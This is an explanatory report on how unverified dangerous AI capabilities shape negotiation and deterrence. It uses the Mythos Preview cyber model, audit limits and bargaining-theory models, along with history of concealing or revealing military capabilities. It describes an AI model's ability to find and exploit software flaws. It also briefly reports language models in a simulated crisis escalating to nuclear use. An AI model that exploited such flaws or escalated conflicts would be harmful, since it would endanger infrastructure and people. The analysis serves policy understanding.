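# How unverified dangerous AI capabilities affect negotiations and deterrence

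## What an unused and unverified capability is

A dangerous AI capability is an AI model's ability to do serious harm if somebody directs it to, for example by breaking into the computers of a hospital or power company. In April 2026 governments had to ask what such a capability changes when nobody has used it for harm and outsiders cannot confirm that it exists. On April 7 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at the time). According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave it only to more than fifty chosen organisations, an arrangement called a restricted release. Officials in most of Europe then had to decide whether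 to issue warnings, pay for repairs or write new rules without having tried the model themselves.

### Capability, claim and use

The capability, the claim that it exists, and its use can each change what people do in such a case. A company with no such model could publish the same announcement, and ministries that believed it would hold the same emergency meetings, because they would be responding to the claim alone. The capability can also have an effect without any public claim. If a company has the model and keeps quiet, rivals who don't know about it cannot react, but the company may bargain harder or spend differently because of what it knows, and so may a foreign intelligence service that has found out. If the capability is used in an attack, people respond to the damage.

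The *holder* of a capability is the developer or state that has it or claims to have it. The definition includes bluffers because an observer often cannot tell who is bluffing.

An *unused* capability is one that its holder has not used to cause harm. The holder may still have tested it or used it defensively. Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had spent weeks using it to look for zero-days (software flaws unknown to those who could fix them), and developers had already fixed some of the flaws it found. Those fixes made software safer whether or not any government believed the announcement, so anyone assessing the capability's effects has to count the effects of defensive use separately.

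### Four grades of evidence

How seriously an observer should take a claim depends on the evidence they have. A developer might say, for example, that its model can take over the control software of a common make of water pump.

| Grade of evidence | What the observer has | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | The developer's word | Everything: a liar could publish the same statement |
| Partial proof | One flaw in the pump software, which the manufacturer confirms and repairs | Whether the model found the flaw unaided, and whether it could find another |
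| Independent test | A government laboratory's record of the model attacking pumps that the laboratory set up | Whether the attack would work on a real waterworks with staff on watch |
| Use in the world | Pumps that stop in a city, and an investigation that traces the intrusion to the model | Who directed the model, and how many other attempts failed |

A bare claim is close to what economists call *cheap talk*, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. It still has a little value as evidence, because a company with a good reputation could damage it by lying. But a company that raises money on the strength of its models also has a reason to exaggerate.

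Partial proof is better than none, but the holder chooses what to show. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concede in Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that secrecy about unrepaired flaws makes some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published cryptographic fingerprints of the hidden findings so that readers could later check that the company already had them in April.

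Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, sort outside audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest level and judge the top two not yet feasible. So when a government says in 2026 that it has tested a model, it has tested the one it was given, and it probably cannot rule out that the developer has a stronger one. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

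Each of these grades applies to a particular observer. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute independently tested Mythos Preview within a week and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. When Politico asked eight European cyber agencies about the model, only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test anything directly, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Gizmodo reported that the Dutch agency told Politico the actual impact of the flaws was "difficult to verify", the same phrase Anthropic's own researchers had used.

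The Germans and the Dutch could read the British results, but how much those results prove to other governments depends on how far they trust the British. Some of this unevenness is deliberate. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full audit reports to company boards and in some cases to regulators, and redacted ones to everybody else. Delay also contributes. By September 2026, when ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was testing, it was testing a later model, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

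### Threats, and two kinds of doubt

*Deterrence* means keeping another party from acting by making it expect that the action will fail or bring consequences that outweigh the gains. *Compellence* means using a threat to make another party do something or stop doing it. A state that could stop a neighbour's water pumps might say "do not blockade our port, or the pumps stop", which is deterrence. If the blockade has already begun and the state says "lift it, or the pumps stop", that is compellence. A compelled government will probably want better proof before it gives in, because it has to back down in public, while a deterred one can say afterwards that it never meant to act.

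Neither threat works on a party that does not believe in the capability, but belief does not guarantee stability. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between language models, describes the classical view that mutual credibility produces stability because nobody challenges a threat they believe. Yet in its Claude against Claude pairing, where the threats were most credible, the crisis reached nuclear use on turn 4. The pairing with low credibility on both sides reached it on turn 1, so the tournament hardly shows that disbelief is safer. Language models in a game also differ greatly from cabinets in a real crisis.

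*Private information* is what one party knows about its own strength or intentions that the other cannot observe. The two need separate treatment because reducing doubt about one can increase doubt about the other. A demonstration can settle doubts about a capability, but it does not reassure an observer who doubts the party's intentions, and a more impressive demonstration gives that observer more to fear.

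*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with doubt about a state's intentions. It considers a world in which one state, probably the United States, gets AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks well before any other state does. Some writers think this could bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others. The paper describes such capabilities as speculative but suggests that foreign governments might still be extremely concerned. It examines remedies called *costly signals*, actions that are easier for a state with peaceful aims to take than for a state without them. These include changes to the rules on personnel, internal use of the systems and war powers, none of which would show a foreign government whether the AI works.

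In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) defines stability in terms of how countries perceive each other's capabilities and intentions, so his definition includes both doubts. He writes about AI in nuclear forces, where he says the evidence for an empirical assessment does not yet exist, but his account of how perceptions go wrong is useful more widely. People overestimate a technology during an early period of hype, and later they may underestimate it, which creates a "trust gap". An observer who has only a claim to go on cannot tell whether they are overestimating or underestimating the capability.

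### Why AI is hard to assess from outside

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a trained AI model is a file of *weights*, the numbers set during training, and its developer keeps the file secret because anyone who copied it could run the model. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior American security officials and experts, suggests that advances made inside a small datacenter may be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside".

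Secrecy produces a *deployment lag*, the time between when a developer reaches a capability internally and when others can observe it. During the lag, outsiders who study public products are studying the previous model. Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments are of public products, and point out that a model can cause harm without being released externally.

An inspector may have no weapons programme to find. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. A company trying to build a good programming assistant may therefore end up with something a military would want. Arms-control specialists call a related condition *latency*, meaning the ability to build a weapon soon without having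 built it. With nuclear weapons, the missing steps take a good deal of engineering, whereas Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program to examine, some standard tools and an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

A model's results also depend on how hard the tester tries, because they vary with the software tools around the model and the computing power its user is willing to pay for. Pruet and colleagues note that many tasks a model cannot do with little reasoning become possible once it has enough computing power to work through them. The AI Security Institute allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in its simulated attacks, and performance was still rising at that limit.

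A small test can badly understate what a model can do, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50. If no other run would have found it, an assessor who could afford only ten of those runs would have had about a 1 percent chance of seeing the flaw, and would most likely have reported that the model was less capable than it was.

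Tests can also overstate a capability. The British simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

The holder of an unverified capability may not know its extent either. A month before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In internal tests, that model's success rate at writing exploits unaided was near zero. This pattern did not hold for Mythos Preview, and even after building it, the company was unsure how serious the flaws it found were. Outside experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them, but thousands of others still awaited human review. The theory of private information normally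 assumes that at least one party knows the truth, but with a new frontier model, perhaps nobody does.

Officials have much less information. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

### Who has to decide

Developers know the most about a model's capabilities and choose what to show. Their own governments know the next most. Anthropic, for example, was discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials when it made the announcement. But a home government may want the capability for itself, so it is not a neutral inspector. Foreign governments know less, ranging from allies who have a test report to rivals who have only a press release.

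Users are the most mixed group, and include the software companies and banks that would have to withstand an attack. A bank may want to inspect a dangerous model because it fears the model or because its competitors already have access. In May, Schaefer (2026) reported in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that European firms could not test their defences against Mythos. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, had already asked that all relevant institutions be given access, and Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes him giving "competitive distortions" as a reason.

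### What would count as an effect

A change in behavior is evidence that a claim had an effect if it came after the claim and before any harmful use, and if other causes do not explain it. Statements of concern are weak evidence because they are easy to make. A new budget, a postponed product or an offer to negotiate is stronger evidence.

Suppose a bank doubles its spending on computer security in May 2026, after the Mythos announcement. The announcement could explain the increase, but not if the board approved the money in January. If ordinary criminals robbed a competitor in April, the bank may have been reacting only to that. It may also have been responding to the general improvement in AI models' cyber skills, which the AI Security Institute says was already rapid before Mythos appeared. Board papers that name the announcement would help show whether it caused the increase, as would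 a comparison with similar banks that had no reason to react to it.

Even a clean result of this kind would show only that the claim had an effect, because a successful bluff would have changed the bank's behavior just as much. To show that the capability itself had an effect, one would need behavior that depended on something a bluffer could not have produced, such as a bank waiting for the British test results and acting on them.

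Deterrence is the hardest effect to establish. An attack a government called off out of fear looks the same from outside as one nobody planned. To tell them apart, a historian needs records of the plan and of the reason for dropping it, and governments tend to keep these secret for decades.

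## How doubt about a capability changes a bargain

With so few records, scholars rely largely on theory to explain the effects of an unverified capability. They usually start with the question of why wars happen at all. Fighting damages both sides, so if they can roughly foresee how a fight would end, they should be able to agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid the damage. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. According to *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), a review of later research, uncertainty is one of the two main causes of destructive conflict in this literature. The other is the difficulty of credibly promising to keep a bargain, which matters most when one side expects to grow stronger.

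### The bargaining range

Suppose two states dispute the income from an offshore gas field. One, the holder, claims to have an AI model that could shut down the other's naval communications. Call the whole income 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the holder wins with probability p. Fighting costs the holder c_A and the other side c_B, as fractions of the income. On average, a fight is worth p − c_A to the holder and 1 − p − c_B to the other side.

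The holder prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting. The other side would rather give up any share below p + c_B than fight. The *bargaining range* is the set of settlements between those two numbers, all of which both sides prefer to a fight. It is c_A + c_B wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs something. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100, and each could pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. The fight is worth $30 to each of them, so any split that gives both at least $31 is better.

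The range of acceptable splits can vanish if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each person felt certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. But Fearon doesn't think this disagreement alone explains a war between rational leaders. Each should realise that the other may know something, and they would find a settlement by sharing what they know. He argues that they don't share it because they have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, since a side that looks stronger gets better terms.

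### One offer and two kinds of holder

Now give the holder a 0.7 chance of winning if its AI capability is real and a 0.5 chance if it is not. Fighting costs each side 0.1. A fight is therefore worth 0.6 to a holder with the real capability and 0.4 to a bluffer. The other side cannot tell which it faces, and believes with probability q that the capability is real. It makes one offer, which the holder either accepts or answers by fighting. (A holder that does equally well either way accepts.)

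Only two offers make sense for the other side. If it offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4, because both kinds of holder accept. If it offers 0.4, it keeps 0.6 when the holder is bluffing, but a holder with the real capability fights. The other side has a 0.3 chance of winning that fight and loses 0.1 by fighting, so the fight is worth 0.2 to it. If q is the probability that the capability is real, the low offer yields an average of 0.6(1 − q) + 0.2q, or 0.6 − 0.4q. That is more than the certain 0.4 from the high offer whenever q is below 0.5.

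The general formula comes from comparing what the low offer saves with what it risks. Write p_H for the holder's chance of winning with the capability and p_L for its chance without. Against a bluffer, the low offer saves the other side p_H − p_L. Against a real capability it loses c_A + c_B, the full cost of a fight that the safe offer would have avoided. The two balance when (1 − q)(p_H − p_L) = q(c_A + c_B), which gives the threshold

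q* = (p_H − p_L) / (p_H − p_L + c_A + c_B) = 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

Above the threshold, a bluffer gets 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it would have got if the other side knew it lacked the capability. Below the threshold, a side that has the capability is offered 0.4, turns it down and fights, although both sides would have preferred any deal giving it between 0.6 and 0.8 to fighting. Leverage here comes from the other side's belief that the capability exists, and the capability itself matters only because it makes the holder willing to refuse.

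A holder that really has the capability gets 0.6 on average whether or not the other side believes it, because the other side makes the only offer and never offers more than it must. If the two sides instead settled in the middle of the range, a believed holder would get 0.7, a gain of 0.1 from being believed.

A claim that half persuades a rival can be more dangerous than one the rival dismisses. Suppose q is the probability the rival assigns to the capability being real. If the rival's beliefs are right on average, the chance of a fight is 20 percent when q is 0.2 and 49 percent when q is 0.49, but it drops to zero when q is just above 0.5.

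Fearon's example of an underrated capability is the Japanese army of 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia refused to make real concessions because it expected Japan to settle for less, and Japan went to war. Fearon adds that Japan couldn't have convinced the Russians by announcing how good its forces were, since they had no reason to believe it.

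### Why an announcement changes so little

Suppose q is 0.3 and the holder announces that its AI model works. If the announcement raised the offer from 0.4 to 0.6, every bluffer would make it too. The other side would then learn nothing from it and go back to offering 0.4. Fearon proves a general version of this result for announcements that cost nothing. Unless the side making the demand chooses at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change. His proof covers doubt about the cost of fighting. In the gas-field example, the doubt is instead about the chance of winning, as in Reed's 2003 version of the one-offer game.

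Doubt leads people to discount true warnings as well as false ones. On July 21, 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders discounted the warning even though Russia meant it.

Better evidence can sometimes make war more likely. Fey shows that rational learning can have this effect because new information changes what each side demands as well as reducing its doubt. The same can happen in the gas-field dispute. Suppose the other side starts with q at 0.6, so it makes the safe offer and nobody fights. It then tests the holder's AI model with a method that never gives a false alarm but misses a real capability one time in five. If the test finds nothing, q falls to about 0.23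 and the other side switches to the low offer. Testing therefore raises the overall chance of a fight from zero to 12 percent. The other side would still want the test, because its average result rises from 0.40 to about 0.46.

### When doubt matters most

Changing the numbers shows which disputes are most sensitive to doubt. In the table, p_L stays at 0.5 and the cost is the same for both sides.

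| Case | Advantage if real (p_H − p_L) | Cost of a fight to each side | Threshold q* | Gain from a successful bluff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cheaper fight | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Costlier fight | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Larger advantage | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Smaller advantage | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

When a fight would do little harm, the other side will risk one unless it is 83 percent sure that the capability is real, but when a fight would be ruinous, a one-in-four chance is enough to make it concede. A larger claimed advantage is more tempting to fake, and the other side must also be more confident that it is real before conceding. Peace is therefore most at risk when a capability would greatly change the odds in a fight that neither side much fears. Leaders who expect little damage at home might see a cyber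 conflict this way, though such fights would also destroy less.

Doubt hurts the other side most at the threshold. With q at 0.5 in the original example, it gets 0.4 on average, but it would average 0.5 if it could learn the truth before making an offer, so it should be willing to give up as much as 0.1 to find out. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government dividing resources with rebels and reaches a similar result. Once the government has chosen to risk war, a small increase in uncertainty can sharply raise the chance of one. More uncertainty always leaves the government, which proposes the split, worse off, so it has reason to cooperate in reducing it.

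A better procedure than a single offer could avoid the fight in the original example, but not in the one where fighting does less harm and q is 0.5. In the original example, the fight comes from the other side's gamble on better terms. A mediator could propose 0.6 for the holder, and both sides would do at least as well as by fighting, whatever the value of q. In the second example, a holder with the real capability wants at least 0.68, but the other side expects to lose six times in ten and would rather fight than give up more than 0.62, so no single division works. The mediator also couldn't give real holders more than bluffers, because the bluffers would then pose as real holders. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) states the general result that any bargaining process that never ends in war must give every type of leader the same amount.

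In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay consider two states that each have private information about their strength. They prove that if the combined costs of war are low enough, every bargaining procedure that leaves the states free to reject a settlement carries some risk of war. The proof doesn't depend on who speaks first or how many offers there are, so it is much harder to dismiss than a result from a single bargaining game.

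### When silence is a bad sign, and when it isn't

In theory, almost every developer that can prove its model's capabilities has a reason to do so. Suppose ten developers have models of strength 1 to 10, each knows its own score, and any of them can prove it for free. An observer assumes that a silent developer has the average score, 5.5. Developers with scores of 6 and above then disclose to avoid being underestimated. The average among the silent falls to 3, so those with 4 and 5 disclose as well, and the process continues until only the weakest has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this *unraveling*. If it worked for dangerous capabilities, governments could treat every silent developer as harmless.

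Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, argues that leaders have often found credible ways to reveal what they have without losing much. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria. The ambassador could read the treaty for himself, but checking a claim about an AI model may take weeks of testing, and a test may reveal how the attack works.

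Inferring weakness from a developer's silence also requires that the developer know its model's score. Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out that states spend resources to learn their own military capabilities, as Russia did in its 1999 Zapad exercises, partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. A developer that hasn't run the expensive tests may be silent because it has no results yet, so an observer who knows this can't conclude that the model is weak.

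*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a nation facing one adversary that would attack if it were weak and another that would strike first if it were becoming strong. Proof of strength would deter the first but provoke the second. Whether the nation does best to keep both uncertain about its strength depends on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is.

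### Deliberate ambiguity

Even with a single adversary, a state may refuse to reveal a capability that it has. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a big power that must decide whether to attack a small one that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons. The small power chooses whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. Inspections cost almost nothing and are always accurate. These assumptions are optimistic, particularly for AI, but they rule out expense and error as reasons to refuse inspection.

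The small power doesn't know how aggressive the big power is. A *hawk* attacks whether or not it finds weapons, a *dove* normally doesn't attack, and an *opportunist* attacks only if the other country is unarmed. The big power worries that the small power's leader may be "crazy" and might pass the weapons to terrorists. Inspectors can't resolve that worry by counting weapons, because the count doesn't reveal the leader's intentions.

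In a made-up example, an opportunist gains 0.2 by attacking a small power but loses 1 if that power turns out to be armed. It also loses something by leaving an armed country alone, because the weapons may spread. This loss is 0.1 under a normal leader and 2 under a crazy one, so if an armed country has a 10 percent chance of having a crazy leader, the average loss is 0.29. If P is the chance that the country is armed, the expected payoff is 0.2 − P from attacking and −0.29P from holding back, so the opportunist holds back once P passes about 28 percent. This doubt protects even a country with no weapons, an effect Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt", a phrase from accounts of Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

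An armed country that might otherwise gain by showing its weapons stays quiet because the big power could take the display as a sign that the armed country's leader is crazy. The big power would then attack, since attacking would mean a net loss of 0.8 and holding back a loss of 2. When the armed country stays quiet, the big power can't distinguish it from an unarmed one, which protects the unarmed country. In the model, ambiguity can last only if the big power fears weapons in a crazy leader's hands enough to attack when it sees such a display. Otherwise armed countries would always disclose, and ambiguity would unravel because silence would show that a country was unarmed.

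Ambiguity also deters only opportunists, since doubt doesn't change what hawks or doves do. If the big power were sure that normal leaders never built weapons, it would fear only the crazy ones, and it would want to attack them. Some countries with normal leaders must therefore actually arm for the unarmed ones to be safe, much as a bluffer in the gas-field example depends on others really having the capability.

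Baliga and Sjöström's most surprising result is that the big power may do better without inspections. If inspectors always reveal the truth, an opportunistic big power attacks any country it finds unarmed, so the small power has a strong reason to arm. Without inspections, doubt about whether it is armed already gives the small power some protection, and it may decide not to buy weapons. Ambiguity can therefore benefit every type of big power when weapons are expensive enough that the small power would rather avoid buying them, but not so expensive that it wouldn't build them even with inspections. When weapons are cheap, the small power probably builds them either way, and an opportunistic big power would prefer inspections.

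The result applies only partly to AI. A frontier developer that gets a dangerous capability as a by-product, as Anthropic says it did with Mythos Preview, spends almost nothing extra to get it, so it would be risky to leave such a developer alone in the hope that it won't acquire one. A country several years behind might have to spend so much that it would decide not to try.

Ambiguity also causes mistakes. Some opportunists take the risk and attack a country they would have left alone had they known it was armed. If this happens often enough, the small power may be worse off for having hidden its weapons. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* starts with two states that have no secrets. Each still has reason to keep the other guessing about how much it has invested in its forces, even though this creates a risk of war. On this account, governments produce much of the doubt themselves,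 so they would resist better sensors or inspectors.

### Where the assumptions are weak

The gas-field example treats each side as one person who bears the full cost of a fight. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, though he sets the point aside. If the leader making the offer bears none of c_B, the threshold q* rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and that leader will gamble against some claims that a leader who bore the cost would respect. The side holding an AI capability may also be divided. A company might know what its model can do and want to impress investors, while its government makes the threats and has to rely on the company's account.

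The example also assumes that both sides know each other's costs of fighting. Fey and Ramsay show that without this knowledge, a peaceful procedure still always exists if both sides agree on the odds of winning and are unsure only about costs. An arbitrator can give each side a share equal to its known chance of winning, which is what it would win on average by fighting, and both avoid the costs of a fight. An unverified AI capability creates a more dangerous kind of doubt, about strength, which removes the agreed odds that this solution depends on.

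A demand to shut down an AI project may not divide as easily as income from gas. Suppose the states could only split the prize in half or give it all to one side. If both sides knew the capability was real, its holder would refuse half and the other side would refuse to give up everything, so they would fight even without any doubt about the capability. Fearon thinks that truly indivisible issues are rare, because states can add money or link the dispute to another one. In this example, a side payment of 0.1 would be enough to avoid a fight. He concedes that domestic politics often rules out such deals.

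The result may depend most on the assumption that the holder would carry out its threat. Suppose using the AI model would bring retaliation that reduces the holder's payoff by an extra 0.2. A fight with the model is then worth 0.4 to the holder, the same as a fight without it, so the capability adds no leverage, however firmly the other side believes in it. If the other side is unsure about retaliation, it has to multiply the chance that the capability exists by the chance that the holder would use it. If those chances are 80 percent and 50 percent, the result is 40 percent, which is below the threshold, so the other side makes the low offer.

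Fearon's reading of the diplomatic record suggests that leaders treat doubt about an opponent's willingness to fight differently from doubt about its strength. In a crisis, they often revise their view of how willing the opponent is to fight. In theory, they should also take a tough bargaining stance as a sign that the opponent is stronger than they had thought, but Fearon wrote in 1995 that he did not know of a single clear instance of this. A holder that refuses every offer in order to show that its AI works may therefore convince the other side only that it is stubborn.

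## Why showing a capability can weaken it

Showing a capability to rivals who doubt it can convince them that it exists, but it can also help them defend against it. An army can show foreign officers a new tank because the tank will still work afterward. But if a country discovers a rival's hidden way into its power grid, it can close it. A *clandestine capability* is one that loses some or all of its value once the adversary knows how it works. Attacks that rely on zero-days are a clear example.

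*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) describes the dilemma of a state with a clandestine capability. Revealing the capability may allow an adversary to find a countermeasure, but hiding it leaves the adversary "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

The gas-field dispute shows how this can lead to a fight. Suppose that proving the capability would let the other side repair most of the weakness, cutting the holder's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.55. The other side would then believe the holder but offer it only 0.45, because that is all a fight would now be worth to the holder. If the holder says nothing and the other side takes it for a bluffer, the offer is 0.4, but the holder can refuse and fight, which is still worth 0.6 to it. The holder does better by keeping the secret and fighting, even though the fight leaves the two sides 0.2 worse off in total.

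### When a state can afford to show

Scholars had mostly assumed that states always hide clandestine military capabilities. Green and Long think the choice depends on whether the holder has another way to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond. Long explained how these two factors combine in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), an International Security interview about their article.

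| | Adversary could fix the weakness quickly | Adversary would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Holder has no substitute | Hide it | Depends on how long the fix would take |
| Holder has other ways to do the job | Depends on how good the substitutes are | Show it |

According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, point out that it might have been a great advantage in a war, but that the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. The United States would therefore have had reason to keep the programme secret, since revealing it could have led the Soviets to fix them.

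After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration made the opposite choice and released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the shootdown. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist the expensive overhaul needed to block this one.

The value of showing a capability also depends on timing. In an all-out war, Long expects a state simply to use what it has. In a crisis, he thinks showing a capability usually gains little, because the adversary can back down, fix the weakness it exploits and return to the dispute two years later. He sees more value in showing it during long peacetime competition, when doing so can influence which weapons a rival builds.

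### The submarine case

During the 1960s the US Navy was very good at finding the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Tracking them was one of Washington's few ways to get warning that the Soviets were preparing for a major war. American officials feared that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter if they learned how easily the Navy could hear them, so they kept the capability secret.

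The United States lost the secret anyway when John Walker and his accomplices in the Navy passed it to the Soviet Union. The Soviets began building longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay close to home, where Soviet forces could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of its advantage.

In the 1980s the Navy's leaders began to discuss the recovered capability publicly, including in testimony to Congress. By then they were confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, no matter how much the Soviets knew about American methods. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to "show the Soviets the mountain", meaning an American military industry too far ahead to catch.

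Long considers these disclosures fairly effective. But an American policymaker can only say what Washington intended, and only Soviet records could show whether anyone in Moscow gave up a project because of them. In *The Third Battle*, a history of the submarine rivalry, Cote (2000) titles his chapter on 1980 to 1990 "Acoustic Parity", which suggests that the Soviets were catching up in quietness during the same years. The effect of the spy ring is also hard to isolate. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) writes that better missiles let the Soviet navy act on an old preference for defence, so it might have moved its submarines closer to home even without Walker.

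### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state may be able to prove that a weapon works without revealing how. This is one form of *selective disclosure*, in which a state chooses what to reveal, when, and to whom. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken argues that rivals unaware of an opponent's secret weapons may become overconfident enough to start a war, and he recommends deliberately revealing some of these weapons.

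Revealing a capability can help a rival decide what to research, even if the method stays secret. In the 1980s, according to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false details about the technology. French intelligence had obtained documents showing which Western technologies the KGB was trying to steal, so the Americans knew what the Soviets wanted to learn. In 1988 the CIA reported no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth, but it said that what the Soviets had learned helped them anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research.

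Total secrecy also causes practical problems. Holmes warns that a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Green and Long describe classified war games in which participants without the right clearance learn only that some secret capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". Diplomats whose bargaining position depends on a secret AI model might know as little about it.

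Green and Long's two conditions concern the holder and one adversary, but other countries may also be watching. Allison and Herzog (2020) responded to the article in *Correspondence*, an exchange about the risks of technological diffusion, or the spread of a technology to others. Suppose a state shows a weapon because its main rival would need ten years to counter it. If a third country can copy the weapon in two years, the state may have to defend itself against the same weapon. Diffusion therefore makes showing a capability less attractive, even in the table's best case.

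### Why cyber threats are hard to make

Cyber weapons lose value faster than most weapons once disclosed. A zero-day that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars is worth almost nothing once it is public, according to *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016). Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

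If a state threatens to stop a neighbour's water pumps and proves it can by naming the pump controller and its flaw, the neighbour's engineers can fix the flaw or disconnect the controller. Without those details, theneighbour can't tell the threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem*. The two governments might reach a deal if the neighbour could look at the evidence and promise not to act on it, but nobody would trust that promise. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints for Mythos Preview's hidden findings to try to get around the same problem.

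States may therefore signal with weak capabilities, because they lose little by revealing them. Borghard's *Lost in Cyber Translation* discusses a reported American operation that flooded the networks of North Korea's military intelligence agency with traffic. Someone in the Trump administration apparently leaked the operation to the press. The leak did not reveal a way into the agency's networks, because the operation did not require access to them. But it caused only a temporary disruption, and North Korea could easily have confused its meaning with that of the president's threats on Twitter. Borghard thinks the signal may have done more harm than good.

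Even an opponent convinced of a state's general skill may doubt that the state can attack a particular target today. Borghard and Lonergan point out in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that a state may not have the right capability for retaliation when it wants it, and that the capability's effects are uncertain even if it does.

Showing a capability doesn't always weaken it. Criminals who lock a company's files can tell it exactly what they have done and still collect a ransom, if paying costs less than rebuilding the system. Gartzke and Lindsay add that an attacker might hide malicious components in hardware that the target can't replace before a crisis ends. A reputation for skill may also discourage serious attacks in general. They think the United States probably gained some of this benefit when Stuxnet was exposed, although many American officials deplored the leak.

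### Secret access to an opponent's command systems

Gartzke and Lindsay are most worried about secret access to the systems that control nuclear weapons. Nuclear states can show their missiles fairly freely because little can defend against them, and doing so helps each side see how terrible a war would be. But a state that reveals its access to a rival's control systems will lose it, because the access lasts only while the rival doesn't know about it.

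If one state in a crisis has secretly disabled the other's ability to launch missiles, it sees no need to back down. The other state also stands firm because it still believes its missiles protect it. Each is acting sensibly on what it knows, and the attacker can't warn its opponent without losing the advantage. In the gas-field example, the side facing the holder knew that a capability might exist and could allow for it, but a government that doesn't suspect an intrusion won't.

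Gartzke and Lindsay work out what they would expect in other versions of the crisis.

| | Target detects nothing | Target detects an intrusion it cannot fix in time | Target detects an intrusion and fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real intrusion | War | The attacker extracts concessions, or the target strikes first | Growing hostility |
| No intrusion | Deterrence holds | A bluff succeeds, or the target strikes first | Growing hostility |

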